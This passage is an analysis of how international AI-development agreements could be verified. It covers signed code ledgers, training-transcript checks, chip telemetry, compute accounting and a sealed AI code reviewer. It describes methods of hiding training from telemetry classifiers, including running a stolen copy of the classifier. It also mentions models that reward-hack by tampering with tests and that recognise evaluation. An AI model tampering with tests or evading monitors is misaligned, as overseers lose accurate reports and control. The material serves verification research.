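The records are much stronger evidence when checked against each other. Suppose the researcher from the earlier example tests a new training method in a pair of runs. This should leave a commit, two jobs in the scheduler, two runs in the tracker and perhaps two models in the registry. If each system stores the others' reference numbers, a simple program can find entries with no match in the other systems. A commit that nobody ran is normal, since people often abandon code they have written, but a job with no tracked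 run or a model with no corresponding job needs an explanation. Scher also suggests comparing the records with things outsiders can see, such as product releases. A new model on sale should be in the registry, and its improvements should be traceable to the recorded work.

### Huawei's source code and the equipment in use

British reviewers have held a company's source code without being able to confirm that it matched the product. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, which belonged to the Chinese telecoms company's British subsidiary, examined equipment that Huawei supplied to British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported on the centre's work to the government's National Security Adviser. In its *1st Annual Report*, for 2014–15, the board said it was satisfied that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated.

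Three years later the board was much less confident, and its *2017 Annual Report*, covering 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance". A major reason was the gap between source code, which people can read, and the binary, the file that a compiler makes from it and the equipment runs. IT Pro's *UK gov: Huawei hardware could pose national security risk* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre wanted repeatable builds, so that HCSEC could routinely show that a binary in British networks matched one built from the source code it held. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quoted the board as saying that Huawei could not "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary".

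The same source code can produce different binaries for innocent reasons. Compilers may insert the date, a folder name or a tool's version, and engineers may build from slightly different copies. The board's *Annual Report 2019* again gave only limited assurance about long-term risks. But it ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report: Huawei Telecom Software Could Be Backdoored Without Notice* described the remaining danger that Huawei could give the reviewers a clean version and install another.

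Capacity Media reported that Huawei had committed to binary equivalence for officially released versions of all carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) noted progress on this during 2020 but found no overall improvement towards the software quality the National Cyber Security Centre expected.

AI research has a similar problem. Much training code runs directly from readable source, so reviewers have less compiled software to worry about. But a run's behaviour also depends on its settings, outside software libraries and uncommitted changes. The committed code might contain a harmless training method while the run used an altered library. Researchers also routinely run uncommitted code because it is quicker, so inspectors who treated every mismatch as suspicious would mostly investigate untidy record-keeping. The developer would first have to make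 its runs repeatable, as Huawei had to do with its builds, and this might take years if it started only after signing an agreement.

### Fingerprints and a signed ledger

The fingerprint, or hash, that annawang would compute from a model's weights can be computed from any file. If a developer files the hash of its code when a run starts, any different code it substitutes later will have a different hash. Git, the most common version-control system, already does part of this. Each commit's identifier is a hash that covers the commit's content and the previous commit's identifier. Filing the latest identifier therefore makes it possible to detect whether someone with enough access has rewritten any of the earlier history.

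Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code, which inspectors could audit later. He takes the idea from a paper on nuclear disarmament, *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019). The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start of any disarmament process, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets. The paper proposes that North Korea commit to the full list at once by handing over a single hash, then reveal the sites one at a time.

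The same steps could work for AI research:

1. When a job starts, the scheduler, not the researcher, computes hashes of the code as it will run, the settings, the software libraries and the list of data files.
2. It adds a secret random number and a public one, and computes a single hash from the whole record. Without the secret number, an inspector could guess common settings and test each guess against the hash. The public number comes from outside the company and shows that the developer did not prepare the hash before that number existed.
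3. Each day the developer hashes the runs' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. This arrangement is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
4. The developer signs the root, together with the previous day's signed root, and sends it to the verification authority. Each filing thus binds the developer to all the earlier ones.

The authority receives a few dozen bytes a day and learns nothing about the research. If it later asks about one run, the developer hands over that run's record and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. For a tree of a million runs, there are about 20 of these hashes, and they reveal nothing about the other runs. A record can also have layers, so that the developer first reveals the account and the number of chips, then the settings and the code if the authority still has questions.

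This could also help with Scher's worry about confirming that the right review happens every time. The AI reviewer could read the full records inside the developer's building and attach their hashes to its report. Inspectors could then pick random ledger entries and check that the reviewer had read those exact files.

A developer can still omit a run from the ledger without leaving a gap. Philippe and colleagues deal with the equivalent problem with a tree that has a place for every point on a grid of North Korea, 151,200 in all, although they expected only 100 to 200 sites. If the Americans suspected a location, North Korea would have to show what it had committed to for that location, even if that was nothing. If the location was not in the declaration, a special inspection would follow.

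An AI ledger could have a place for every chip in every hour. For 10,000 chips over a 30-day month, this would take 7.2 million places and a tree of 23 levels. If the developer marked a chip as idle, that would be a signed claim, and a power reading that showed the chip at work would contradict it. This adapts the nuclear scheme, and the cost of running it at a large developer is unknown.

Cryptographers keep improving the underlying methods. Philippe and colleagues noted that researchers had produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. SHA-1 is an older hash function that many Git codebases still use. They recommended combining several hash functions, so that the result stays secure if one fails. In arms control, cryptographically protected declarations are still only proposals. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR,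 suggests using them for empty missile silos. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport".

### Checking that training happened as recorded

A developer could still file a false record on time. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own ledger, which links training data to the finished model. An auditor can confirm that the entries are intact and traceable, but not that the computation ran as they describe. Repeating every run would verify the computation, but the auditor would need as much computing as the developer.

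In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a way to confirm which data produced a model using less computation. In their scheme, the developer gives a verifier a training transcript containing the data, code and checkpoints. A hash of the dataset helps determine the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data would scramble that order, so it would be very hard for a developer to invent a false dataset that fitted the checkpoints.

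The verifier then tests each checkpoint on the data from the stretch of training just before it. The checkpoint should show an unusual drop in error there, because a model briefly fits data it has just seen better than similar data it hasn't. Choi and colleagues made fake checkpoints by blending the weights of real ones, and detected them by testing only 1 per cent of the data. If a stretch still looks odd, the verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the weights, allowing for small differences between machines.

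Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They estimate that the new tests take 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. When they secretly added data to one stretch of a run, the memory test missed it, because the verifier cannot test data that it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that stretch, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy. They acknowledge that a modest addition in a few stretches would escape detection. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist in advance.

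Retraining is the most important check for a limit on research methods, because if a developer secretly used a prohibited training method, the declared code would probably not reproduce the saved weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, proposes repeating parts of a run in a data centre that both sides trust. This could confirm practically all of the run's properties, including the model's architecture and settings. The report also suggests that chips could save occasional snapshots of their memory to compare with the transcript, and estimates that this capability is one to five years away.

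Different types of chip round numbers differently, so an honest rerun of training can drift away from the original. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the developer supply extra information that lets an auditor with other hardware remove this effect. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step in a signed chain and replay a random few. They fingerprint a much smaller projection of the weights instead of hashing billions of them, so that tampering either changes the fingerprint or has to alter many weights at once. At 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory. An auditor can also ask whether a given item was in the training data. Their fast version relies on the developer being unable to alter a disguised program on its own machine, which is a lot to assume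 about a hostile state.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, deal with outsourced fine-tuning, in which a client pays a provider to adapt an existing model. The provider seals a record of every step, and only then does the auditor draw the steps to replay. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor draws *s* of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

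where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and 10 draws, the chance is 5 per cent for a single false step and about 41 per cent for ten. By the same formula, a 90 per cent chance of drawing one of five false steps takes 74 draws, more than a third of the run. Replay is therefore cheap against a developer that deviates throughout a run and expensive against one that deviates briefly.

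To improve the odds, Xia and colleagues sampled more heavily from steps where the reported error or the change in weights looked unusual. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests with altered learning rates. When the cheating consisted of skipped steps, which did not look unusual, the audit took 38 per cent longer than with purely random sampling. The developer also records the figures that guide the sampling, so it could smooth them. Sealing the figures prevents later edits but does not ensure that they were accurate when recorded. The working prototype fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters.

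Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace replay without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a given answer, proofs that each training step was correct, and proofs of a single property of the training or the result. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proving the whole training process still takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. The paper's method instead proves how well a finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations it covered took 131 seconds. Such a proof could help verify a limit on capabilities, but it would not reveal which training method the developer used.

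All these methods start from a run that the developer has declared. To find undeclared runs, inspectors need evidence from the chips themselves.

### Telemetry from the chips

When a model answers a query, data passes forward through it. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Training therefore takes roughly three times as much computation and energy for the same amount of text, and the power draw of the chips running it follows a distinctive repeating pattern.

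*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether ordinary chip readings are enough to detect hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to and from the chip. None of these reveals the code, the data or the weights. They collected 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to data-centre chips. Training accounted for 867 runs, inference for 352, and other activity, such as simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining or an idle chip, for 185. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It mistook 3.06 per cent of non-training activity for training.

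They then ran five rounds in which they tried to hide training from the classifier and retrained it on each attempt. They lowered the chip's activity, imitated cryptocurrency mining, mixed training into a stream of queries and spread it over several chips. In the last round they assumed that the evader had stolen the classifier. The evader could then, for example, run a copy of it and train only while the copy rated training as unlikely. Tricks of this sort fooled the existing classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After being retrained on other tricks from that round, the classifier caught between 43 and 87 per cent of training disguised in a way it hadn't seen. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread across several chips, which is more relevant to large models.

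These results assume that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the machine could invent them or replay readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signed channel to the verifier, and a secure start-up process for the monitoring software.

Inspectors could also measure power use themselves. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models that the classifier had not been trained on. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest to detect was a light form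 of fine-tuning that updates a small part of the model, hidden among ordinary queries. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time when it had not been trained on this disguise. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98 per cent. This disguise is poorly suited to testing a new way to train a whole model, because most of the weights never change.

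The probe needs physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on only one chip. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, inspectors might have to move a few hundred probes around at random. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) treats measurements of chip use as a complement to attestation, in which hardware produces cryptographic evidence of its own state.

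Reviewers cannot determine from telemetry alone whether training is prohibited, because a hospital fine-tuning a diagnostic model and a laboratory testing a better training method would both count as training. Scher expects most realistic definitions of prohibited research to be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity alone. Telemetry is more useful for checking the other records. If the scheduler lists a job as answering customers' queries but the chip's power draw looks like training, the reviewer knows to investigate that job.

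### Reconciling the chip time

The verification authority reconciles compute by multiplying the number of declared chips by the hours in the period, then subtracting the chip time that declared runs account for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a related mechanism, compute accounting by analogue sensors. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100 chips. In a 30-day month of 720 hours, the chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If declared runs account for 6.9 million, then 300,000, or about 4 per cent, are unaccounted for.

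An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, or 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40 per cent utilisation. At that rate, one chip would take about 700 hours to run an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP, about the size that sufficed for half of the innovations in Barnett's study. More than 400 such experiments could fit in the gap.

Most of it would probably have a dull explanation. Chips break and wait for repair. A large job may need 2,000 free chips at once, so the scheduler leaves 1,500 idle until another 500 are available. Runs crash and restart from their last checkpoint, and the tracker may count only the successful part. Engineers test new machines, and researchers leave interactive sessions open overnight. The authority could shrink the gap by asking for evidence of each cause, perhaps with this result:

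| Explanation | Evidence | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | Power readings near the idle level | 150,000 |
| Repairs | Tickets that match the chips' serial numbers | 70,000 |
| Crashes and restarts | Scheduler logs and error reports | 50,000 |
| Unexplained | None | 30,000 |

The remaining 30,000 chip-hours are enough for about 43 experiments. Each would use only about 0.01 per cent of the month's chip time, and no developer is likely to keep accounts that exact. So even with good bookkeeping, the authority can't use the totals to rule out small experiments.

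A developer could also hide work within the declared 6.9 million hours. Suppose those hours were all training, and the developer reported 40 per cent utilisation when the chips really ran at 41. The declared work would have taken only about 6.73 million hours, leaving about 168,000 hours, enough for 240 experiments, inside runs that appeared to be fully explained. Replaying a few stretches of the declared runs would help, because it shows how long the work takes as well as whether the weights match. But a difference of one percentage point is hard to detect, and serving customers' queries is harder to check than training because demand changes by the minute.

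Random checks on individual chips would be more useful than more precise totals. Suppose the authority picked 1,000 of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours at random and could reliably establish what each chip had been doing, from an independent probe or a trustworthy chip log. The sample would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one hour of a hidden programme that used 30,000 chip-hours, and about a 9 per cent chance for a single experiment of 700 chip-hours. An organisation that ran one such experiment every month would have about a one in three chance of going undetected for a year. The sample would not cover chips outside the declared stock.

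## How an AI reviewer would judge code and experiments

Complete records can show that a developer did the work it declared, but the AI reviewer still has to decide whether the agreement allowed that work. Scher covers this step in one paragraph, proposing that an AI system screen all of a declared organisation's code, and possibly its logs and documents, and release only findings that bear on compliance. His sample finding includes the one-sentence conclusion that some code implements a novel training algorithm and therefore counts as prohibited research. He doesn't describe how the system would reach that conclusion from the code.

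### The steps of a review

The table shows one way an AI reviewer could judge code and experiments. Some steps come from published proposals, and the rest are inferences from how developers keep records and how engineers review code.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the version | Takes the code at a commit whose hash the developer has filed | Published: Scher mentions a signed ledger of code |
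| 2. Group | Sorts commits into projects | Inferred |
| 3. Join | Links each project to the runs that used its code | Inferred |
| 4. Describe | States what each change does | Inferred |
| 5. Compare | Looks for the method in a catalogue of methods known before the agreement | Partly published: Scher would check training runs for novel methods but describes no catalogue |
| 6. Match | Finds the clause that covers the change | Published, in the sample finding |
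| 7. Cite | Lists the commits, runs and documents behind the match | Inferred |
| 8. Return a verdict | Chooses "permitted", "controlled", "prohibited" or "cannot tell" | Partly published: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has a two-way version for monitoring AI queries |

The reviewer needs a fixed version of the code because engineers keep changing it during the review. Filing a hash of that version lets an inspector later repeat the review on exactly the same files.

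The reviewer would need to group commits, because a single commit is usually too small to judge. A researcher trying out a new training method might make 30 commits in a month, most of them to fix mistakes in earlier ones. The reviewer could group these by author, task number, the files they touch and the runs that used them. However it groups them, it should also compare the current code with the code on the day the agreement took effect, to catch small efficiency gains that add up.

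The reviewer should describe each change before it consults the rule. An engineer can check a plain description against the code, regardless of their opinion of the treaty. If the rule changes, the reviewer could also compare the old descriptions with the new wording instead of rereading all the code. The descriptions should be based on what the code computes, because programmers reuse old names and a developer may write code to mislead a reviewer.

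Scher proposes checking whether each algorithm in a training run on a monitored cluster was already known or is irrelevant to frontier AI. The same test would suit smaller experiments. Published methods are fairly easy to list. Secret methods that a developer was already using when the agreement began are harder to list, and a reviewer would flag them as new if they were missing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), suggest an algorithm registry, which could be as simple as a hash of each algorithm and its owner's name. Authorities that had seen an algorithm in full, such as a national regulator, would publish their judgment of it. This would make cheating riskier for the developer, because its own government would have vouched for the algorithm.

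Developers would have a reason to register every half-formed idea as an old method. To limit this, the authority could require each developer to file a hash of its whole code history and run records on the first day, and count a method as old only if those files include its code and at least one run.

Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans with the authority beforehand. An automated system could screen the plans quickly, and the reviewer could later compare what a team did with what it had planned. Scher argues that a violation would then mean either that the authority had misjudged the plan or that the developer had gone around registration, which is itself a flagrant breach. He concedes that it is hard to predict what research will lead to.

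Even a correct judgment shows only whether the work complies with the rule as written, so a reviewer could correctly pass every project at a developer whose models were still becoming dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* stresses that determining whether a technical rule achieves its policy aim requires a separate analysis.

### Four changes in one month

Suppose that an agreement prohibits any new architecture or training method that cuts the computing needed to reach a given test score by 20 per cent or more. Any other new method that makes general-purpose models more capable, or cheaper to train or run, is classed as controlled. The agreement permits everything else. "New" means not in the catalogue. In one month, a hypothetical developer records 46 commits and 64 runs, which the reviewer sorts into four projects.

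| Change | Commits | Runs | Records that decide the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate adjustment | 1 | 1 | Code | Permitted |
| New attention mechanism | 31 | 12 | Code and run history | Prohibited |
| Tool for interpreting a model's internals | 9 | 43 | Code, run history and project documents | Permitted, except for three runs: cannot tell |
| Faster serving routine | 5 | 8 | Code and timing results | Controlled |

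The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. An engineer adapting a model for customer service might lower the rate halfway through by changing one number in a settings file. Lowering the rate during training is a standard technique, so the reviewer only needs to find it in the catalogue. If the rule limited effects whether or not the method was new, the reviewer would also have to check the run history. A hundred runs at different rates would suggest that the engineer was searching for a better way to train.

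Three researchers write a new version of attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. The reviewer can tell from the code what the new version computes, and the catalogue contains nothing like it. The code doesn't show whether it works well, so the reviewer checks the experiment tracker, which has two runs of both the old and new versions at each of three model sizes. The new version needs 6 per cent less computing than the old one at 0.3 billion parameters, 14 per cent less at 1 billion and 23 per cent less at 3 billion.

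The saving at the largest size crosses the threshold, so the verdict is "prohibited". If the team had stopped after two sizes, the verdict on the same code would have been "controlled". If the largest runs used about 10²¹ FLOP each, they would fall below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold.

The developer might reply that 23 per cent was luck, since two runs with identical settings can give different scores. The authority could then repeat the test. Harack and colleagues suggest catching developers who understate what their models can do by running small experiments on known data, which would estimate how an algorithm's performance grows with scale while keeping the algorithm secret. If the smallest runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOP each, an H100 running at 40 per cent utilisation would take about 13 hours to repeat one old run and one new run at that size. Repeating such a pair at the largest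 size would take eight of these chips about six days. The authority could do this for a disputed case but not for every project.

The interpretability tool records a finished model's internal numbers while the model answers questions, and it picks out the parts that affect the answer most. The code shows that it isn't a training method, because it never changes a weight. According to the run history, the team used it 40 times on a model the developer already sells and three times on the experimental models with the new attention mechanism. The project's research plan describes a study of why the commercial model gives false answers, which accounts for the 40 runs. No document explains the other three. They might have been a safety check, or they might have helped the researchers improve the mechanism. The reviewer returns "cannot tell" for those runs and asks for the team's notes. If the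 purpose is still disputed after that, people will have to decide.

The serving routine changes how the software groups customers' queries, so that chips spend less time waiting. In the timing runs, it gives the same answers with 30 per cent less chip time. This agreement classes the routine as controlled because it is not in the catalogue and makes models cheaper to run. The verdict depends entirely on the agreement's wording, since nobody would dispute the facts. Under the narrower version of MIRI's Article VIII, a reviewer with the same records would probably class the routine as permitted.

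A developer can also improve a model by giving it better training data, and the code might then show little more than a new file name. Scher expects such improvements to be hard to define and detect. He suggests that an agreement might limit how much of the training data AI systems generate, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. To check such limits, the reviewer would have to read samples of the data as well as the code.

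### Keeping the code secret

Developers won't readily show their code to a rival government, so the usual proposal is to run the reviewer somewhere neither side can see into and release only the result.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and his co-author Lisa Thiergart use the term "AI-powered zero-knowledge work" for an AI system doing a long job with sensitive data and outputting only a result that isn't sensitive. The term comes from cryptography, but here there is no mathematical proof that nothing leaks. In November 2024 they rated the idea's feasibility as medium and thought it would take one to four years to develop. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) sets out conditions under which a model could act as a trusted third party. The model must keep no memory of the data, information must flow along a fixed path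 that the parties can check, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

Harack and colleagues describe a data centre where this could happen. Applied to code review, their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer files hashes of its code and run records as it works.
2. Both sides inspect the reviewing software, and the developer may refuse to let a particular test run.
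3. The developer sends its records to the centre in encrypted form, and software there checks them against the hashes.
4. The reviewer runs on chips with confidential computing, a feature that keeps data secret during processing and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. Nvidia's H100 already has it.
5. The finding leaves the centre, and the software deletes the records.

The centre would ideally stand in a neutral country. Both sides would guard it, and normally nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory, in case the other tried to seize the building. The developer's own chips would not need confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think that construction could start immediately, but acknowledge that the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. *Verifying International Agreements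 on AI* also lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure as something still to be built.

The reviewer can't tell on its own whether it is running in a sealed environment. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) points out that a language model's computation is the same there as on an ordinary server. Any evidence about where it is running has to arrive in its input, either as a plain claim or as an attestation from the hardware. The parties therefore can't rely on the reviewer to withhold information when it is outside the sealed environment, and the hardware and software around it have to provide the protection.

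Developers may refuse to send all their code abroad every week. The reviewer could run in the developer's own building instead, but then the developer would control the machine. Harack and colleagues warn that a capable state with unrestricted physical access to hardware can defeat any control built into it. As a compromise, routine reviews could run on site, and inspectors could repeat a random sample at the neutral centre. If a developer had tampered with 50 of 1,000 reviews, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. The inspectors would have to compare verdicts instead of wording, because an AI system can phrase the same finding differently each time.

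A reviewer with no memory would also struggle to notice savings that build up over many months. It could reread all the earlier records every time, which would take a lot of computation, or keep encrypted notes that only the approved software could open. Those notes would summarize the developer's best ideas, so spies would want to steal them.

### How much the finding should reveal

The shortest finding is a single bit, a yes or a no. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes software that monitors AI queries and sends the other country only a brief result, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee working on isolated computers could then examine the rejected queries.

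Longer findings are riskier because, as Scher notes, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. A sentence reporting that a new attention mechanism saves 23 per cent at 3 billion parameters would show a rival where to look. Short verdicts also leak information. Harack and colleagues observe that a government could learn quite a lot about how a developer works by running a series of tests, each checking for one algorithm. But a verdict contains far less information than an explanation. A choice among four verdicts carries two bits, so 1,000 verdicts carry 2,000 bits, while a single 50-word explanation stored as ordinary text takes up about 2,400.

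A bare "prohibited" is very hard to contest, because the developer doesn't know which of its 46 commits caused the problem or which clause it broke. To answer the charge, it would need something like this:

```
Verdict:        prohibited
Rule:           new architecture, saving of 20% or more
Catalogue:      no match
Evidence:       31 commits (hashes attached), runs 118-129
Deciding fact:  23% saving at 3 billion parameters
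```

The developer could then argue that the runs used different data, or that a paper published before the agreement describes the same mechanism. The evidence comes from the developer's own files, so sending it back reveals none of the developer's secrets. The authority could receive only the verdict, and the developer could receive the full record.

However, a dishonest developer could use the records to learn what the reviewer looks for. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would hide both the query-monitoring software and its judgments from the country it monitors. Disclosing a catalogue match could also reveal that a competitor had been using the same secret method. The authority might therefore send reasons only after an adverse verdict, naming the files, runs and clause but leaving out the reviewer's instructions and other developers' catalogue entries. A developer would still learn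 something from each accusation, but a company facing penalties needs to know the case against it.

If the developer contests the facts, somebody may have to look at the code. As a last resort, Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors, who would work inside the neutral centre and see only what the developer agrees to show them. Each assessor would send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from far away. Because nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, the proposed precautions range from a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI company to years of living on an isolated site. Harack and colleagues consider the harshest version unworkable in most cases. To reduce the burden, they suggest showing assessors the most sensitive material early in their service and giving them less sensitive work afterwards, while they are still under restrictions.

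### Who supplies the reviewer

Many of the models best at reading code come from the companies under review. If Anthropic's model reviewed Anthropic, a rival government would suspect that the model had learned to overlook the company's research. A developer would be just as wary of a model from a rival state, which might flag harmless work or hide stolen details in the wording of its findings. In a military example from Harack and colleagues, a state uses a secret test to find out whether another state's AI system recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Inspecting the reviewer's software would not rule out such tricks, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, and nobody can yet read those the way an engineer reads code.

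The two sides could build the reviewer together. Scher and Thiergart imagine a jointly designed "Evaluations Bot" that tests each country's models. Because both countries would help design it, both could be confident that it was competent and had no hidden way to leak secrets. The same approach could produce a code reviewer. But Scher and Thiergart warn that a model capable enough for a given task may not be trustworthy. The model would also need to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, better than 2024 models did.

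A jointly built reviewer might also conflict with the agreement it was meant to verify. Scher's measures to keep AI systems from doing prohibited research include a possible cap on computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and a maximum score on tests of AI research skill. A model trained under those limits would probably be a poor reviewer, because recognising a new training algorithm takes much of the same knowledge as inventing one. The parties would have to exempt the reviewer and guard it closely, or choose a model from before the agreement and freeze it. A frozen model would gradually fall behind the research it had to judge, although updates to the catalogue would help.

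Alternatively, each side could supply its own reviewer, and both would read the same files in the sealed environment. Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for tests of AI models, in which several parties develop tests separately and any difference in the results leads to closer scrutiny. Two reviewers might disagree about the attention mechanism because they read the runs differently, and the authority could settle that by repeating an experiment. A disagreement about the serving routine would more likely concern the wording of the rule, which is a matter for the Research Controls division. The method is weaker if both models make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on similar data.

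The sides would also have to agree on how much of each reviewer's instructions to disclose. The inspecting side wants to keep some of them secret so that developers can't prepare for them, while the developer wants to read everything that will run on its code. Harack and colleagues would make the infrastructure public and keep some of the test content private. A developer could refuse a test, but other states would hold the refusal against it if the test was plainly reasonable. Harack and colleagues also suggest swapping a secret part of a test for a public equivalent. If the reviewer's behaviour then changed sharply, the secret part was probably doing something other than its declared function.

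## Work that could be either prohibited or permitted

In the earlier example, the reviewer could not classify three runs of an interpretability tool, because no document explained what they were for. Sceptics of code review can argue that this will happen constantly, since the same change often makes a model both safer and more capable. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an agreement prohibits a piece of AI research depends on the purpose or the effect of the work.
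2. Source code shows neither its purpose nor its effect.
3. A reviewer that reads source code therefore cannot tell prohibited research from permitted research.

### What the records show about purpose and effect

The premise about purpose and effect is true of MIRI's Article VIII but not of every possible limit, since rules about named techniques, waiting periods or chip time depend much less on either. Inspectors can measure an effect by repeating an experiment, but they have to guess at a purpose. A rule that counted only effects would avoid that guesswork, but it would treat a researcher who stumbled on a better training method the same as one who had been looking for it. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this in Article IX of their draft, which has each state set up a secure channel for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries.

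Source code can give a reviewer some evidence of both the effect and the purpose of an experiment. A reviewer can often work out part of the effect by counting operations. An attention mechanism that compares each word with 200 earlier words instead of 10,000 needs less computing per step, although only training runs show whether the model still learns as well. Code also gives some evidence of purpose because researchers write code to measure what they care about. Someone who wants a more honest model will write a script that counts false answers. But nearly all training software records how quickly the model's error falls, so finding that measurement in researchers' code proves little about their purpose.

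The run history is better evidence because it shows what the researcher did with the results. In this invented example, a project whose stated aim is to reduce false answers tries three versions of a training method:

| Version | False answers | Computing needed to reach the same general test score | What the researcher did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 100 | Dropped it |
| B | 7% | 103 | Dropped it |
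| C | 11% | 85 | Repeated it at two larger sizes |

Version B best meets the stated aim, but the researcher pursued version C, which takes the least compute to train. A single choice like this could have an innocent explanation, such as a bug in B's code. If the team chose the version that takes less compute nine times out of ten, the reviewer would have good grounds to doubt the stated aim. Courts reason similarly when they infer from a large quantity of a drug that its owner meant to sell it.

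Scaling tests, which repeat an experiment at several model sizes, are good evidence of the work's effect but weak evidence of its purpose, because a safety team also needs to know whether its technique still works on a larger model. The reviewer would learn more about purpose from what the team measured at each size and whether the sizes went well beyond any model the developer uses.

The strongest evidence is how the method is used later. If a technique from a safety project appears in the settings of the developer's next large training run, its effect on capabilities matters whatever its inventors intended. However, this evidence arrives after the research is done, and a developer could wait years before using the result. The authority could also test finished models for improvements that the declared work doesn't explain. Scher would treat such gains only as a reason to investigate. Researchers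 cannot reliably predict how changes in training will affect a model's abilities, and models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

A developer that understood all this could hide its purpose quite well. It would write a sincere-looking plan, run the script that counts false answers, pursue version B and remember that version C saved 15 per cent. The sceptics' conclusion is therefore wrong about most ordinary work but roughly right about the work of a careful deceiver. Against a deceiver, the reviewer has to judge what the experiments taught the developer, regardless of why it ran them.

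### Five hard cases

The hypothetical agreement in the earlier example prohibits new training methods that save at least 20 per cent of the computing and controls those that save less. It helps show where this approach has difficulty.

**Interpretability that speeds up training.** An interpretability tool might show that a fifth of the units in one layer of a model stop responding early in training and never recover. A researcher then changes the model's starting weights so that the units stay active, and training needs 9 per cent less computing. The reviewer can easily permit the tool and class the change as controlled. Tracking the finding is harder because it fits in one sentence. A colleague could hear it over lunch and make the same change in another codebase three weeks later, with no reference to the tool. A reviewer might connect that change to the tool if it read all of the developer's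 code, but not if it looked at each project separately.

**Fixes for reward hacking.** Reward hacking means that a model in reinforcement learning earns its reward without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that check a program. Scher and colleagues cite it, along with lying to users, as a behavior that developers have failed to train out of current models. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 programming tasks, 25 of them by tampering with the tests. The developer protects the tests and trains again, and the model now passes 60, all without tampering. Real successes have risen from 45 to 60, but the recorded score has fallen from 70 to 60, so a reviewer that relied on recorded scores would conclude that the model had become less capable.

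More evidence would not show whether this fix counts as safety work, because the same change made the model both more honest and more capable. The agreement must specify how to classify it. It might let the developer use the fix but require training to stop once the model solves 45 tasks honestly, as many as before. But the developer would still reach that level with less training and would still know how to go further, so the fix would probably belong in the controlled category.

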